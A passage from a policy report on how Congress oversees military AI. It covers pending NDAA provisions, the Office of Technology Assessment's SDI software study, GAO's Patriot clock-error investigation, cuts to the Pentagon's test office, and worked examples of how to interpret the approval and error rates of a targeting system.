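A statute may also outlast the technology it was written for. The HALO Act ties the department to its AI ethical principles as they stood on 1 January 2025 and to a strategy from June 2022. That stops a secretary from weakening the standards by rewriting the documents, but it also preserves any mistakes in them. One answer is to let provisions expire, as Beyer's second-source check does after five years and Kelly's reporting duty does after six. Another is to write requirements for people rather than software. A duty to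 record what the officer saw and how long he had will make as much sense in ten years as it does now.

The main argument for legislating is about responsibility. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told Small Wars Journal that Congress was responding to a fear of legal and ethical exposure if autonomous systems killed civilians with no clear human decision-maker in the chain. The bills would reduce that risk, but people approved the strike at Minab, so a bill that only required a named decision-maker would have changed nothing there.

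The administration says that the chain of command should answer for military AI and that the department should revise its own rules, as President Trump ordered in June. If a human is already in the loop for every "critical" decision, as a department official has said, a law requiring this would place little burden on the department, provided that Congress defined "critical" and exempted the fastest defences.

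Hegseth's appeal to democratic control in the Anthropic dispute also supports legislation, since Congress is elected and the NDAA is its usual means of setting such limits. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges Congress to do so in the fiscal 2027 act.

### Where the legislation stands

The House passed its NDAA on 22 July. The Congressional Research Service gives the vote as 216 to 212, which resolves the conflicting tallies in news reports. On 30 June the House had rejected the first set of terms for debating the bill, 198 to 224, and it approved the second by only three votes. Under the second set, the House bill also carries the Safeguard American Voter Eligibility Act, an elections measure unrelated to defence, which gives negotiators another issue to dispute.

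The record of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* shows another motion to take up the bill on 27 July, after the failed Senate vote of 14 July. The Senate had still not passed its version by late October. After Democrats won both chambers in November, The Legal 500 called total defence spending the hardest point in the negotiations, followed closely by how Congress should respond to possible renewed military action against Iran. Senator Tim Kaine, a member of the Senate committee, expected the NDAA and the defence spending bill to "get resolved at the same time" (Defense Daily's *Kaine: NDAA Conference, DoD Approps Heading For Resolution On Similar Timeline*). The AI provisions therefore depend on a deal over issues other than AI.

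No final text appears to have come out by early December. Over the past half-century, Congress has enacted the NDAA an average of 45 days into the fiscal year, which this time would have been mid-November.

The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command is part of the same negotiation. The Arms Control Association reads the Senate bill as requiring a command for robotic and autonomous systems, while Inside Unmanned Systems reads it as permitting one. The command would develop doctrine and joint training, so its officers would strongly influence what "appropriate" judgement means in practice. The department is going ahead in any case. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes a memo, published on 3 December, that includes plans to name a leader for the President to nominate by early January.

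If Congress does not finish work on these bills before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, they will all lapse and members will have to reintroduce them. Their prospects might then improve. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) expects Reed, whose bill supplied most of the Senate's text, to chair the Senate committee and Adam Smith to chair the House committee. Supporters of stricter rules therefore have some reason to prefer a delay to a weak compromise in December. The President could still veto what the new Congress passes, although Congress overrode his veto of the NDAA for fiscal 2021.

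## How Congress examined missile defence: the Office of Technology Assessment and the Patriot inquiries

Several of the 2026 bills would have the Department of Defense test its AI systems and report to Congress. Those reports will be of little use unless someone working for Congress can judge whether the tests were good. Congress had such help in the 1980s and early 1990s with missile defence, another field in which computers had to make decisions faster than people could. The Office of Technology Assessment examined a proposed missile defence system, and congressional auditors examined the Patriot after it failed in the Gulf War.

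### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, after a decade of complaints that lawmakers depended on the executive branch for technical advice. The Congressional Research Service report *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes Senator Edward Bartlett, who objected in 1963 that committees got their expert advice from the same scientists who had conceived a program and would spend the money.

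A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed the Office. Any committee chair could request a study, including on behalf of the senior minority member. The board could also start one, as could the director after consulting the board. Executive agencies had to hand over information the Office asked for, and the board could issue subpoenas by majority vote. In the late 1980s Congress capped the staff at 143, so the Office relied heavily on contractors and outside advisers. Its reports set out options and their likely consequences but did not recommend one.

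Congress ordered the Office of Technology Assessment's best-known defence study in the appropriations act for fiscal 1986. The Office was to assess whether the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan to stop Soviet nuclear missiles in flight, was feasible and could survive an attack. Negotiators added a requirement that the study cover the software.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) lists an 18-member advisory panel. The panel included executives from Hughes Aircraft and McDonnell Douglas, scientists from the nuclear weapons laboratories, and David Parnas, a computer scientist who argued that nobody could ever be confident of having found the last serious error in missile defence software. Another member, Victor Vyssotsky, had been responsible for the software of SAFEGUARD, an earlier American missile defence. The chief scientist of the Strategic Defense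 Initiative Organization (SDIO), which ran the missile defence program, attended as an observer. The panel advised and criticized, but the Office alone was responsible for the conclusions, so no member could veto a finding.

Secrecy caused more trouble than disagreement among the experts did. The Office delivered a classified report at the end of August 1987 and then had to agree with the Department of Defense on what to make public. Talks made little progress until SDIO stepped in that November. Staff from the Office and SDIO revised the whole text into a version both considered unclassified, but the department still refused to clear the last three chapters, on how an enemy might defeat the system. When the Office published the rest in May 1988, it included the missing chapters' tables of contents and summarized their main conclusions at the front. It said the chapters contained nothing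 an adversary did not already have, and that the department's position "stifles rational public debate".

### Software that only a war could test

SDIO proposed to build the system in three phases. Even in the first, hundreds of satellites would have to work together, and the software would track hundreds of thousands of objects and choose when to attack thousands of them. People would set the alert level and switch the system on, and computers would then choose the weapons and targets. This would have been an autonomous weapon system under the definition in Directive 3000.09.

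The Office judged that there was a "significant probability" (one large enough to take seriously) that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in war. It defined catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90 per cent of performance, a threshold it admitted was arbitrary.

Both sides agreed that software of this size would contain errors, but they disagreed about whether anyone could trust it anyway. The Office's doubts began with the limits of testing. It gave the example of a pocket calculator that adds two eight-digit numbers. If each number can be positive or negative, there are about 40 million billion possible additions, and checking one per second would take 1.3 billion years. Testers therefore try a sample of situations and hope that the rest are similar. For SAFEGUARD, they had fired one or two missiles at a time at a test version of the system. A full Soviet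 attack would be nothing like that, and a simulated attack would rest on guesses about Soviet tricks and the effects of nuclear explosions on sensors, which nobody had real data to check.

Supporters of SDI often cited the telephone network as a huge computer system that worked very well, but it had become dependable through use. Engineers who designed and maintained its switching systems wrote to Congress that, even after rigorous tests, new software had about one error per thousand lines when it joined the network. They could route calls around a failed switching centre while they repaired it. Engineers would have no chance to correct a missile defence's errors between its first battle and its second.

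Extra safeguards can also introduce errors. The space shuttle had four identical flight computers and a fifth running different software as a backup. Twenty minutes before an early launch, the backup could not synchronize with the other four, and NASA had to postpone the flight. The Office expected further trouble for SDI because programmers would have to change the software for each new Soviet countermeasure, and each change could introduce new errors.

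### The Pentagon's reply and what Congress did

SDIO officials replied that the software problems were manageable and that adequate testing would be possible. They added that the services had put earlier weapons, including the Minuteman missile and the Aegis ship-defence system, into use without complete tests. The Office printed this reply beside its own finding.

It also gave SDI's supporters a better argument. The United States and the Soviet Union already relied for deterrence on nuclear missiles that neither had ever used in war. Soviet planners could not be sure that the American defence would fail, so even a doubtful one might discourage an attack. This is a reasonable case for a limited first phase, but it gives little reason to rely on the defence to protect the country once deterrence has failed.

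The comparison with Aegis looked less reassuring within weeks of the report's release, when the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner. The shootdown shows that tests have to include the crew, but it does not support the Office's argument about software, because Aegis had recorded accurate data.

Others exaggerated the Office's finding. In April 1988, the Los Angeles Times news item *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* stated that the system "likely would" fail catastrophically, whereas the Office had found a probability worth taking seriously. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* listed the report among what it called incorrect assertions that such a system was not feasible. But the Office had written that questions about dependability might never be resolved, which is a claim about what anyone could know before a war rather than about feasibility.

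The report gave members five options, ranging from developing whatever technology was ready to returning to the smaller research program that preceded SDI. It is hard to show that the report changed any votes. Congress was already giving the program less money than its planners wanted before the study was finished. In the summer of 1988 Congress passed a defence authorization bill that limited SDI further, and Reagan vetoed it partly for that reason. The United States never built the three-phase system, at least as much because the Soviet Union collapsed as because of doubts about software.

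### The error in Patriot's clock

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery was protecting the air base there but did not fire. By May, Army investigators had concluded that a computer problem was responsible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*.

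Howard Wolpe, who chaired the investigations subcommittee of the House science committee, wanted someone outside the Army to examine the failure. He asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), then called the General Accounting Office, whether software had caused it and, if so, what the fault was and what the Army had done about it. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the auditors interviewed the officials who maintained the software and read the Army's analyses, then examined the program's instructions and repeated the key calculations.

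After Patriot's radar detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer predicted the area where it would appear next, called the range gate. The radar then processed only what was inside that area. If the prediction was far enough off, the Scud was outside the gate, so the system could not track it and the crew had no confirmed target to judge.

The prediction depended on the time, and Patriot's clock counted in whole tenths of a second. The computer multiplied this count by 0.1 to convert it to seconds. Computers store numbers in binary, which cannot represent 0.1 exactly, just as decimals cannot represent one third exactly. Patriot's computer kept only the first 24 binary digits, so each tenth of a second came out about 0.000000095 seconds too short, or roughly one part in a million.

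In 100 hours the clock counted 3.6 million tenths of a second. Multiplying that count by the error in each tenth gives a total error of 0.34 seconds. A Scud travelling at 2,000 metres per second covers nearly 700 metres in that time. The errors and shifts below come from GAO's table, and the counts are calculated from the hours.

| Hours running | Tenths of a second counted | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
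|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,000 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 288,000 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 720,000 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 1,728,000 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 2,592,000 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 3,600,000 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The multiplication reproduces every clock error in the table to four decimal places, but GAO made two mistakes elsewhere. It printed the computer's time after 100 hours as 359,999.6667 seconds, when its own error figure gives 359,999.6567. Its figures for the shift in the range gate also imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second, while its text gives 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres per second. At the slower speed, the gate would have shifted about 575 metres after 100 hours.

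Neither error affects the conclusion, because the system's limit can be calculated without the speed. Patriot officials told GAO that the system would lose a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent. Israeli data showed a shift of 20 per cent after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to time, so it would reach 50 per cent after 20 hours. By 100 hours it was 250 per cent, five times the limit.

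In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, the computer scientist Robert Skeel pointed out a gap in GAO's explanation. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If the times recorded for both pulses are wrong by nearly the same amount, the errors almost cancel when the computer subtracts one time from the other. For pulses a second apart, the remaining error would move the gate by about two millimetres.

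Skeel learned that programmers had added a more accurate way of converting the time when they adapted Patriot to fast ballistic missiles, but had not put it in all of the roughly half a dozen places the program needed it. The computer was subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the full error of a third of a second in the result. Skeel does not name his source, but his account explains why the error did not cancel out, which GAO's does not. It also fits the Office of Technology Assessment's warning that changes to complex software can introduce new errors. The Army modified Patriot's software six times during the conflict.

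The Army had enough information to prevent the failure. It received the Israeli data on 11 February and released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned Patriot users about "very long run times" but did not say how long, because officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to fail. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

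### The claim that Patriot beat 70 per cent of the Scuds

In April 1992 a House Government Operations subcommittee looked beyond the failure at Dhahran and asked how well Patriot had performed in the whole war. The Army's project manager for Patriot had judged it successful against 70 per cent of the Iraqi Scuds. GAO's testimony of 7 April, *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), concluded that his two main supporting documents did not support that figure.

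GAO was testing whether the evidence was good enough to support the Army's claim, so its finding does not show that Patriot failed. An unsupported figure can still be right. But the burden of proof was on the Army because it was asking Congress to believe a specific number.

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, went further at the hearing, using television footage of the engagements to argue that Patriots had mostly missed. The footage had the advantage of not coming from the Army, but it was crude evidence. Television records about 30 pictures a second, and a Scud travelling at 2,000 metres per second moves some 67 metres between pictures. A picture of an explosion in the sky cannot show whether the Patriot's fragments destroyed the warhead. Footage of a Scud flying on and exploding on the ground is better evidence because it shows that the warhead survived.

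A success rate also depends on what counts as a success and which missiles are in the total. Suppose 50 Scuds arrive, Patriot batteries fire at 40 of them, and they destroy 28 warheads. That is 70 per cent of the Scuds engaged but only 56 per cent of those that arrived. The first figure would leave out the Scud that hit the Dhahran barracks, because no battery fired at it. A Patriot that knocks a Scud off course but leaves its warhead intact might count as a success over a desert but not over a city.

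Better records could have settled much of the argument. Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders decided not to attach portable ones because they feared the devices might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used them, which is how the Army learned about the drifting range gate. In a follow-up that September, the auditors found the strongest evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 per cent of engagements. The true rate could have been higher, but nobody had collected the data needed to determine it.

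### What made the inquiries work

GAO had access to the program itself, so it could do more than repeat the Army's explanation. At the April hearing, the right to see documents could not make up for measurements that nobody had taken. Congress therefore has to set recording requirements before a system goes to war. The Senate's 2026 rule on keeping the data and logic behind target selection would do this for some systems.

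The independent experts had different roles. The Office's panel brought critics and contractors together before publication, so they could challenge mistakes in time for them to be corrected. Skeel had no official role. He could check GAO's work because the auditors had published the clock errors to four decimal places, and the pattern showed him that the computer had truncated 0.1. If the table had been classified, Congress would not have had this free second opinion. Outsiders could not check the Office's reasoning about Soviet countermeasures in the same way, because the relevant SDI chapters were withheld.

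Wolpe's question also helped because it was narrow. A few auditors could determine whether software had caused the failure, and GAO credits only three main contributors to the work. Judging whether Patriot works would have required someone to define success first. The SDI mandate was far broader, but its instruction to examine software required the Office to cover more than lasers and rockets.

GAO took about eight months to explain one fault that the Army had already corrected. The SDI study took nearly two years, and the dispute over secrecy delayed its publication by more than eight months. This schedule was acceptable because SDIO did not expect a decision on full development until the early 1990s, but it would have been far too slow for a committee that had to vote on an annual defence bill in June.

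### Why Congress closed the Office, and whether to revive it

Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections and set out to shrink the government, starting with Congress's own staff. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the bill that ended the Office's funding, praised its professionals but said GAO and the Congressional Research Service did the same work. The House adopted an amendment to move the Office's functions to the Research Service, but the plan failed after the Senate committee objected that it would harm the Service. The Office closed on 29 September 1995, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The OTA Legacy*.

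Packard was only partly right. GAO mostly evaluated programs that already existed, and the Research Service gave quick answers on legislation. Neither routinely spent two years studying a technology that nobody had built. Senator Daniel Inouye also pointed out that both agencies faced budget cuts of their own, which would make it hard for them to take on specialized work.

The Office's work on missile defence also made it enemies. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called it "obsessed with proving" that SDI was wrongheaded and dangerous. Experts from the SDI office and the Los Alamos laboratory had questioned the accuracy of a 1984 study by Ashton Carter, the physicist who later signed the first version of Directive 3000.09. The Heritage Foundation accused the Office of political bias. Three reviewers chosen by the Office's director praised the study and advised him not to withdraw it, but Heritage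 called them unsympathetic to strategic defence, so their verdict was unlikely to persuade anyone who doubted the Office. Representative Rush Holt, a later supporter, thought the Office had simply seen that the technology would not work as claimed. The 1988 report is better evidence of the Office's fairness than the reviewers' verdict, since it included SDIO's objections and the best argument for an imperfect defence.

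The charge of bias still matters to any attempt to revive the Office. The R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* describes lingering doubts, particularly among conservatives, about the Office's political baggage and whether its model suits Congress now. A more practical objection is that its studies were slow. They could take 18 months or longer and sometimes arrived after Congress had decided. A new office could publish short interim findings, but it would have to give up some of the outside review that made the long reports reliable.

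The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment to Keep up with Science* argues that Congress has taken only small steps towards understanding new technology. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2006 that the National Academies, which advise the government on science, usually seek a consensus on what Congress should do, while many members want to see the options and decide for themselves.

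Congress cut off the Office's funding in 1995 but never repealed its statute, so reviving it would require money and a new board but not a new law. The House voted $6 million for this in its fiscal 2020 bill, but the final act left the money out.

### The team at the Government Accountability Office

Congress has instead built up GAO. In 2002 it funded a trial technology assessment on using fingerprints and similar identifiers at the border, for which GAO consulted 35 outside experts. The Congressional Research Service reported in April 2020 that GAO had set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in 2019 with 49 staff and planned to expand it to 140. That would nearly equal the old Office's cap of 143, though the Office's staff worked only on technology assessment.

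GAO's technology assessment team replaces much of what Congress lost when the Office of Technology Assessment closed. It gives members technical analysts outside the executive branch, in an agency with long experience of auditing weapons. GAO had already shown that it could examine a weapon's software when it investigated the Patriot failure at Dhahran.

Output is harder to compare. GAO produced 16 technology assessments from 2002 to 2019, while the Office produced about 750 publications in its two decades. The Office's count includes background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings, and nearly all of GAO's 16 came before the new team had time to do much. Even so, the gap suggests that Congress went many years with far less of this work.

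The team also lacks the Office's board, which was made up of members of Congress from both parties and both chambers. The board did not stop accusations of bias, but it gave the minority half the votes on what the Office studied. As of 2020, no statute authorized GAO to assess technology. Congress asked for the work only through report language, which later appropriators can drop.

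## How committees can learn what military AI does today

Most of what Congress learns about military AI comes from the Pentagon itself. The office that oversees operational tests is the main internal check on the Pentagon's claims, but it lost most of its civilian staff in 2025. GAO's technologists could tell a committee a good deal about a targeting system, but only if someone has recorded how the system performs and the Pentagon hands over the records.

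### Hearings and briefings

At a public hearing, the chair decides whom to invite, the department decides what its witness will say, and each member usually has five minutes for questions. The Cipher Brief's *Congress Faces a Growing Blind Spot in the Pentagon’s Expanding Budget* describes a House hearing on 30 April 2026 about the Air Force and Space Force budgets. A floor vote ended it after 53 minutes, when seven of the 13 members present had asked questions. At five minutes each, they had 35 minutes to question two services. The other six could send written questions, but officials can draft those answers carefully and nobody can follow up on the spot.

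Even a full hearing can leave out the most useful numbers. Stanley told a House subcommittee in May that Maven had more than 50,000 users and that AI can search large datasets "often more accurately" than an analyst alone. He did not give an error rate, review times or the share of recommendations that people had rejected.

Some of his other statements should have prompted questions. He said GenAI.mil had more than 1.2 million users and had trained more than 30,000 people, or about one user in 40. He also said AI agents on the platform were giving personnel real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict. A member needs no technical background to ask who tested that guidance and how often it was wrong.

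Classified briefings can cover what a witness can't say in public, such as the conditions in which a system fails. But the department chooses the content, and members can't repeat it publicly or check it with an expert who lacks a clearance. A briefing is more useful if the committee sends its questions beforehand and gets written answers, so that it can later compare what officials said with what happened.

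The September hearing on military AI took place before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that can hold hearings but can't write legislation. The five witnesses Military Times named all came from outside the Pentagon, so they could recommend what to measure but couldn't provide the results. Feldstein asked to what extent the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes, and proposed reviews after operations to check whether AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets. Mysyshyn wanted tests under realistic time pressure that also show whether operators can interrupt a system.

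Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the commission that information about military AI had often come from journalists and whistleblowers, not the government. The Minab strike fits that pattern. Leaks can expose a failure, but leakers choose what to reveal, and a committee can't calculate an error rate from a handful of leaked cases.

### Reports that the law requires

A reporting requirement gives the committees information even if no one asks the right question at a hearing. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) sets out the AI duties in the fiscal 2026 act and their deadlines.

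| What the department must do | Deadline | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a steering committee on advanced AI | 1 April 2026 | No public sign of it by 30 June |
| Report on security rules for AI purchases | 16 June 2026 | Owed to the defence committees, not the public |
| Brief Congress on isolated environments for trying out AI | 1 August 2026 | Owed to the defence committees, not the public |
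| Send Congress the steering committee's report | 31 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Finish a standard framework for assessing AI models | 1 June 2027 | Not yet due |
| Assess its major AI systems | 1 January 2028 | Not yet due |
| Notify Congress of a waiver of Directive 3000.09 | 30 days after the waiver | Due only if there is a waiver |

The steering committee matters most for human judgement, because its report must include a strategy with guardrails "to maintain appropriate human decision-making", as Basumallik and colleagues summarize it. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are to lead the committee. But Congress gave it no staff or budget and required it to meet only once every three months, so it may meet three or four times before its report is due. The act doesn't require the department to tell Congress that the committee exists. Senator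 Jim Banks, a Republican, asked in March for a staff briefing on it within 60 days. The armed services committees could now ask for its meeting dates and attendance lists, which would show whether the senior officials came themselves.

The model assessments are not due until 22 months after the war with Iran began, and the department may replace its models several times before then. The requirement covers only systems with at least 500 users a year. Maven easily qualifies, but a targeting tool that 40 people use in one headquarters would not, however many strikes it recommended.

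An earlier act requires annual reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves or deploys, including any that received a waiver. The committees should be able to learn from these reports which weapons have gone through the directive's senior review, something outsiders have been unable to find out.

The department writes all these reports, and it can meet a deadline while answering very little. Congressional staff also have limited time to read them. The fiscal 2027 bills would end roughly 40 reporting requirements, according to Field. This may help if the committees drop the reports nobody uses and ask for better numbers in the rest.

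### The office that oversees operational tests

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reports to both the secretary of defense and Congress. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle exposed poor testing.

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test and evaluation office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, and ended its contractor support. He explained in his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), that some of the office's functions were redundant or went beyond what the law requires, and that they slowed the delivery of weapons.

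Sources differ on how large the Pentagon's testing office was before the cuts. A table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025. A letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026) cites the same audit for a figure of 126, and Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 94 people in post, including military staff. The letter puts the reduction at about 74 per cent of staff and almost 80 per cent of the budget. The two-thirds cut in the department's budget request is smaller, probably because it starts from a different year.

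The office has since regained some positions and had 45 in January 2026, according to GAO, but its land warfare unit, which had gone from 19 positions to four, was back up to only five. The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, partly because some programs had finished testing, merged with others or ended. Even so, the office went from about three programs per civilian position before the cuts to nearly four afterwards, and some of its staff told GAO that they now oversaw kinds of weapons they didn't know well. The office also lost access to its central test data for about two months when the contractors left.

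Fast-track programs are an even larger gap. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 efforts on a pathway for fielding weapons quickly. Some staff feared that the services would use this route to avoid tests the law requires. A committee interested in targeting software should ask whether Maven is on the office's list.

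Hegseth has defended the trade-off, saying in November 2025 that "we mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Soldiers can die waiting for a weapon that is still being tested. GAO also found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes, and although it identified a higher risk of undetected faults, it did not identify a case in which one had reached troops. But the projected saving of $300 million a year is about three cents in every $100 of the defence spending that Senate appropriators recommend for fiscal 2027. That seems a poor reason to give up independent evidence of whether AI works when the administration wants to field it as fast as it can.

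Congress objected to the cuts at the Pentagon's test office, with limited effect. In January 2026 appropriators defended the office in a statement that had no legal force, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Boost Key Pentagon Test Office Slashed by Hegseth* (2026). The fiscal 2026 NDAA went further by requiring the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. Congress had also demanded an analysis of the cuts' effects, which the department had not supplied by May.

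By the end of July the department had removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its public website. An official said adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That concern is plausible for future reports, but foreign governments had years to copy the old ones. Removing them mostly hurts researchers, voters, and committee staff who lack a department access card. The law requires the director to send Congress an unclassified version that can circulate without controls.

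### Auditors and inspectors general

GAO can read the department's documents, interview its officials and publish findings that the department dislikes. Committees largely decide what it examines. The Senate Armed Services Committee requested the audit of the test office in the report accompanying its fiscal 2026 bill. GAO credits the audit to a director and six other people, who worked on it from January to June 2026. GAO briefed committee staff in May, before either armed services committee had approved its fiscal 2027 bill. The audit was much faster than the Office of Technology Assessment's old studies, which suggests that auditors can answer a narrow question within the annual legislative calendar. The reorganization had eliminated the test office's senior deputy director posts, and the House bill has a section on deputy directors of the office, according to Bill Sponsor, a site that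 tracks legislation.

GAO can't make the department act. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations for modernizing weapons testing, including involving testers earlier in a program. According to the letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, the department and the services had addressed none of them by 12 August 2026. Part of GAO's evidence on the test office came from staff who had watched colleagues lose their jobs and had reason to stress the harm, but the figures for positions and programs don't depend on their opinion.

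The department's inspector general works inside the department and can examine records that outsiders would not know to request. The President appoints inspectors general and can remove them, which limits their independence. In May 2026 the inspector general reported on the department's plan for reducing civilian harm. According to Military Times's account of the review, the department had lost or reassigned personnel, stopped paying for a platform that managed data on civilian harm, and let a senior steering committee stop meeting. Federal law requires the department to run a center for civilian protection, but this requirement did not keep the wider effort going.

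The loss of the data platform makes AI harder to oversee, because nobody can measure a targeting system's accuracy without records of mistaken strikes. Klasing told the September hearing that the military has little ability to determine whether AI contributed to a mistaken attack on civilians. The lack of a working system for recording those attacks reduces that ability further.

### People who can judge the answers

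Committee staff usually write the questions, read the classified annexes and draft the law. The chair controls most of the hiring, and the senior minority member has a smaller staff. Staff can follow one program for years, which is their great strength. But a staff member who handles several billion dollars of programs may have no time to learn how a model's score relates to its accuracy.

The Congressional Research Service explains the technology and the law to both parties, and its analysts answer members' questions in confidence. It doesn't audit programs or test software. Its 2019 finding about the directive's senior review covered only what was publicly known, because its analysts didn't have access to the department's files.

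Technical fellows are engineers and scientists who work in a congressional office for about a year, often paid by an outside organization. A fellow who has built image-recognition software could spot a misleading accuracy figure in minutes. But fellows may get a security clearance only shortly before they leave, or not at all, and the committee should know who pays them. University researchers and former officers can help for longer, though many also advise companies that sell to the department.

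The House of Lords used temporary help for its 2023 inquiry into AI in weapon systems. The committee, appointed only for that inquiry, took evidence for most of the year and published *Proceed with Caution* in December. Lords committees can hire specialist advisers for an inquiry, who help members of all parties choose witnesses and test their answers. A congressional subcommittee could do the same by hiring two or three engineers with security clearances to study one system for six months. This would be cheap, but the advisers would still depend on what the department agreed to show them, as the Lords depended on what the British government would share.

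### A request about one targeting system

Suppose such a subcommittee asks how a targeting system performed during one month of a war. The answers below are invented.

| Evidence requested | Department's answer | Next question |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 3.1 for two weeks, then 3.2 | What are the other figures for each version? |
| Test conditions | 95% correct on recent images of open country | How did it do in towns and with old records? |
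| Recommendations made | 1,000 | How many did analysts discard before these reached an approver? |
| Share rejected | 2% | What reasons did officers give? |
| Median review time | 40 seconds | How many reviews took less than ten? |
| Errors found after strikes | 3 | How many strikes did anyone investigate? |

The version matters because combined figures can hide a bad update. If version 3.1 made 10 mistakes in 500 recommendations and version 3.2 made 60 in the next 500, the department could truthfully report an error rate of 7 per cent for the month. The version still in use would have an error rate of 12 per cent, six times that of the version it replaced.

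A median can hide hasty reviews. Half of the reviews took 40 seconds or more, but 450 of the 1,000 could have taken five seconds each without changing the median. The median can also make careful work look hasty if timing starts when the approver opens the file and an analyst has already spent an hour on it. The subcommittee should therefore ask for the time each person spent, with separate figures for buildings and vehicles.

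The three errors are the hardest figure to interpret. Officers approved 980 strikes. If crews carried out all of them and investigators examined every one, the error rate was 0.3 per cent. If investigators examined only 30, it was 10 per cent of those. If they examined only the strikes that journalists had asked about, committees can infer little from the figure about the rest.

A random sample would help more. If investigators picked 100 strikes at random and found nine errors, the true error rate would probably be between 4 and 16 per cent. If they found none, the rate could still be about 3 per cent, or roughly 30 mistaken strikes in the month.

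### What a 98 per cent approval rate can mean

Officers in this example approved 98 per cent of the recommendations. The log could be consistent with accurate software or with nobody checking, although a department official might call it proof of the first and a critic proof of the second. Two imaginary units show how either is possible.

| Out of 1,000 recommendations | Careful unit, good software | Careless unit, poor software |
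|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong ones rejected | 19 | 10 |
| Correct ones rejected | 1 | 10 |
| Approval rate | 98% | 98% |
| Wrong ones approved | 1 | 90 |

The approval rate may also be high because analysts removed most of the bad recommendations before the approver saw them.

Planting known errors can distinguish the first two cases. In an exercise, testers give each unit 900 recommendations they know are correct and 100 they have made wrong. If the careful unit performs as before, it rejects 95 of the wrong ones and one correct one, so its approval rate falls to about 90 per cent. The careless unit rejects ten wrong ones and ten correct ones, and still approves 98 per cent. Airport security services similarly insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage.

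The exercise also gives an estimate of how good the software was in the war. The share of recommendations that a unit rejects has two parts: wrong ones that it catches and correct ones that it refuses by mistake. The error rate is therefore

(share rejected in the war − share of correct ones rejected) ÷ (share of wrong ones rejected − share of correct ones rejected).

Testers measure the last two shares in the exercise. For the careful unit, the error rate is (2 − 0.1) ÷ (95 − 0.1), or 2 per cent. For the careless unit, it is (2 − 1.1) ÷ (10 − 1.1), or about 10 per cent. Both rates match the table.

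The second estimate is imprecise because it depends on small differences. A unit that catches ten of 100 planted errors might have a true catch rate anywhere from 5 to 18 per cent, so the software's error rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 23 per cent. But the exercise leaves little doubt that the unit misses most errors, which is what the subcommittee most needs to know.

The planted errors have to resemble real ones, so testers should include outdated records as well as mislabelled trucks. They should also keep the time pressure realistic and plant some errors near the end of a long shift. Neither the supplier nor the unit should choose the errors. People are likely to check more carefully in an exercise than in a war, so a poor result is more informative than a good one. Testers should not plant errors in live strikes, because an error that nobody caught could kill someone.

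Congress should also avoid setting a target for rejections, because a unit could meet it by rejecting recommendations at random.

### What gets in the way, and what it would cost to fix

Some of this evidence should stay secret. An enemy could use a list of the conditions in which image software misses a launcher to hide its own. The committees could receive that list in a classified annex and ask the department to publish the totals for recommendations, rejections, review times and investigated errors. The totals would reveal much less, though an enemy might still learn something about the pace of operations. Reading the annex requires cleared staff and secure rooms, which cost money. GAO found that the test office's staff had trouble with classified work after losing secure workspace. Each additional reader also makes a leak a little more likely.

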